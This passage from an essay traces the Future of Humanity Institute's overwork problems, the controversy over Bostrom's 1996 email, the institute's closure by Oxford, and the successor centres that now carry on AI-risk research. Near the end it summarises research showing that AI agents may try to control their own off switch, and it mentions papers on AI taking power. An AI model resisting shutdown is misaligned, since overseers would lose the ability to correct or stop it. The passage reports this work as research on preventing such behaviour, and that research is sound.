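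Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree that FHI harmed its own staff through overwork. Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Flynn confirmed the figure and asked people not to admire it, because such efforts had damaged his colleagues' health and family lives. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that FHI had praised people for working like this when it should have fixed the problems that made such hours necessary. When Singh left in 2022, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours.

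In 2019, FHI's members listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Several people foresaw administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Another suggestion, that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents, received ten votes, while the most popular suggestion received 15. As FHI grew richer and needed fewer journal papers to satisfy its funders, it had fewer occasions to show its work to people who might find mistakes in it. Sandberg later thought that FHI had developed a shared picture of the future that needed to be challenged more often.

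### Why FHI stayed

FHI's senior staff discussed several solutions, including joining one of Oxford's colleges and hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed its research. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer, but suspected that the philosophers blocked it. The simplest solution was to leave the university, as the governance group had done, but Ough says staff were reluctant because they valued their association with Oxford.

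That reluctance is good evidence of how much they valued the name. They had a rich donor and a famous director, and they knew from experience how much the affiliation hindered them, yet they hesitated to give it up. They may have overvalued it. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

Cotton-Barratt thought that FHI had at first gained prestige from Oxford and later gave back more than it had received. If so, FHI needed Oxford's name much less in 2020 than it had in 2005. Another participant in the same discussion objected that influence is different from prestige, since a person can be very influential and not at all respectable. This distinction helps explain why the Faculty might not have felt that it got much in return. FHI had advised governments and produced a bestseller, but the philosophers cared more about well-cited papers in leading journals.

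### The 1996 email and the closure

On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent in 1996, at the age of 23, to the extropians' mailing list, where he had also discussed superintelligence. In the email, part of a conversation about offensive ways of putting things, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he believed this, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement around FHI, had found the email and was likely to publish it, so Bostrom published it first.

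Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email and had apologised for it within a day of sending it. He called it unfair that unequal education, nutrition and health care lead to differences in people's abilities. He did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, only that this was not his area of expertise. Many readers thought he should have rejected the idea outright, and some of FHI's own staff disapproved of the apology. Bostrom had benefited from Oxford's reputation for nearly twenty years, and newspapers now named the university in their reports about his email. Oxford condemned the views in the email, suspended him and began an investigation.

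During his suspension, the university barred Bostrom from speaking to his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. Yet when staff asked the university about their future, it told them this was a matter for Bostrom, as director. In August 2023 Oxford told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

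The email cannot explain the whole conflict, because the freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the old list was discussing the email. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had influenced the decision to close FHI, and the university said it had not. He says he was told that Oxford lacked the administrative capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it had just cleared him of racism and was unlikely to say that it was closing his institute because of the email. FHI lost most of a year to the controversy, when Bostrom might have found another host for it, and the controversy probably reduced the number of people at Oxford willing to defend the institute. FHI had also been close to the circle of Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to effective altruism whose cryptocurrency business had collapsed in fraud a few months before the controversy.

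Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April. Oxford told the press that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It recognised FHI's "important contribution" and expected other researchers at Oxford to continue the work. That expectation implies no objection to the subject, but Oxford's statement did not explain what was wrong with FHI's structure.

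### The Cambridge centres

By then other universities had similar institutes. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, and Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director while still travelling back and forth to FHI. Martin Rees, who wrote the cautious foreword to the 2008 book, was a co-founder, according to the centre's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, and his support meant that Cambridge had a senior scientist inside the university who thought the subject respectable, which FHI had lacked in 2005.

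The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016. OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* describes it as a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and FHI was the Oxford partner. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research in every academic field, paid for it. Eleven years earlier FHI had needed a donor with a personal interest in the future, so the grant was a sign that ordinary academic funders had begun to accept the topic.

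Both centres are still open. They belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre that develops AI for human benefit. As of 2026, Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, directs the first and Rachel Adams the second, according to the institute's *People*, which lists 53 people, including administrators. In July 2026 the institute reported that members of the Leverhulme Centre had attended a European Union scientific panel. Its other news that summer included projects on digital wellbeing and AI for social good, so AI risk in the sense used at FHI is only part of what it studies.

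Ó hÉigeartaigh found that the Cambridge arrangement had its own drawbacks. Bostrom was a professor who could run FHI as he wished, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh was a junior academic who answered to a board of senior professors, most of whom did not work on existential risk. He has said that the centre differed from what he would have built alone. Such a board makes it harder to pursue a strange idea for ten years, but much less likely that one person's bad relations with the university will close the centre.

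### What remains at Oxford

The Oxford institute most like FHI was the Global Priorities Institute, which was also part of the Faculty of Philosophy and studied how to do the most good. Ough described it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible", and presented it as having survived the same bureaucracy. It closed at the end of July 2025. The history on its website gives no reason, so the closure may have had nothing to do with the Faculty. The closure still weakens Ough's comparison, because the institute published steadily in leading journals but lasted seven years, compared with nineteen for FHI despite its quarrels.

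Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy. It promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, language that FHI might have used. Ough noted that the lab had an entirely new staff and was much more attached to classical philosophy than FHI had been.

More of FHI's work on AI has moved to the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first grant. The School's AI Governance Initiative is directed by Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, who helped produce the estimate that automation threatened 47% of jobs. It lists Ord as a senior researcher and Ben Garfinkel, formerly of FHI's governance team, as a postdoctoral researcher. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years for technical research there. That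 is slightly more than £1 million a year, about as much as FHI's whole income in 2017. FHI's largest donor was therefore still willing to fund AI research at Oxford a year after the closure, but through a different part of the university.

Other former members preferred to work outside the University of Oxford. Sandberg joined a new research centre in Stockholm. Bostrom became principal researcher of a small organization called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and said he had had enough of academia. By 2025 Ord and Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar at FHI, were also working with Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought has its office in the city of Oxford but has no connection with the university.

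### Where the work gets its standing now

In 2008 FHI tried to impress government officials with its Faculty's research grade. The Oxford Martin School now does nearly the reverse. Its *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* cites, as evidence of the AI Governance Initiative's importance, the senior roles that people affiliated with the initiative hold at the European Union's AI Office and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). Neither body existed when FHI was at its height. The School also says the initiative brings "academic credibility" to policy design, so it evidently thinks officials still value a university's name. Both claims come from the School, which has a reason to advertise itself.

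The initiative's work with governments fits that description. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* reports that the initiative held a closed meeting in New Delhi with two policy institutes before the 2026 international AI summit in India, and that India's technology ministry made the meeting an official event of the summit.

AI companies have become another source of standing for work on AI risk, and FHI has influenced them more through its people than through its papers. Dozens of its former staff work at the leading developers, in think tanks or for governments. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, helped to create the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which every major language model now depends on. Developers also still use a test of models' truthfulness that Owain Evans designed with two of FHI's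 research scholars.

A company's researchers can examine its newest models before outsiders can, which gives them an authority on technical questions that a philosophy faculty never had. But their employer also sells the models, which gives readers a reason to be cautious about its safety research. The civil servants in Doberstein's study trusted advocacy groups least, presumably for a similar reason, because they expected those groups to find what suited them. Government institutes have less to gain from reassuring results, though they often depend on companies for access to the models. Neither problem makes the research wrong, but each is a good reason to want some work by people with no stake in the results.

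Independent nonprofits are harder to assess. Sandberg says that the Centre for the Governance of AI has had great success since it left Oxford, which suggests that a group can leave a university without losing its audience. But the Centre had first spent four years at Oxford, as had the people at Forethought, most of whom began building their reputations at universities. The Singularity Institute started with neither a university base nor academic reputations, and it took more than ten years to gain similar attention. A university post may matter most at the beginning of a career or an institute, when outsiders have little else to judge it by.

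That is also when a warning would be most dangerous to the person giving it. In 2025, in one of the Global Priorities Institute's last projects, Lucius Caviola and three colleagues studied how warning about risks to society can damage the warner's reputation. Karnofsky had noticed that AI researchers feared such damage. They have less to fear now that governments and companies employ people to work on AI risk.

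Refereeing still plays a part in research on AI risk, especially for philosophical questions. The Global Priorities Institute listed 13 works by its philosophers on risks from AI. Six appeared in academic journals, one at a conference on technical AI safety, and four as working papers. The other two included advice to the United Nations. In 2005 there was almost no such literature. Now general journals such as *The Philosophical Quarterly* publish papers on whether AI could take power from humanity, and *American Economic Review: Insights* has published a paper by an economist affiliated with the institute that weighs the growth AI might bring against the risk of extinction.

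Some of these papers test the older arguments. In *Philosophical Studies*, Adam Bales examined the claim that an advanced AI would have to behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value, since otherwise others could exploit it through a series of bad trades. He concluded that the argument fails. Much of the reasoning about what a superintelligence would do assumes that it would behave this way, so a referee in 2008 might have raised this sort of objection, but few people were then in a position to publish it.

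Elliott Thornley's work on switching machines off is an example of how the field now combines refereed and unrefereed research. In 2024 he published theorems in *Philosophical Studies* showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to control their own off switch, even when they have to give something up to do so. In working papers, he proposed solving this with an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and so has no reason to give anything up for either. With four colleagues he then trained simple programs to behave this way and presented the results at the safety conference in 2025. Philosophers can check the theorems without a computer, but someone would have to run an experiment to learn whether the training also works on a large language model.

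Policy research relies much less on journals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) has 29 authors and was published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative itself, much as FHI had published its own survey in 2008. That many authors can catch many of one another's mistakes, and an official who needs advice this year cannot wait for a journal. But journal referees, unlike the 29 authors, have no stake in whether the report is published.
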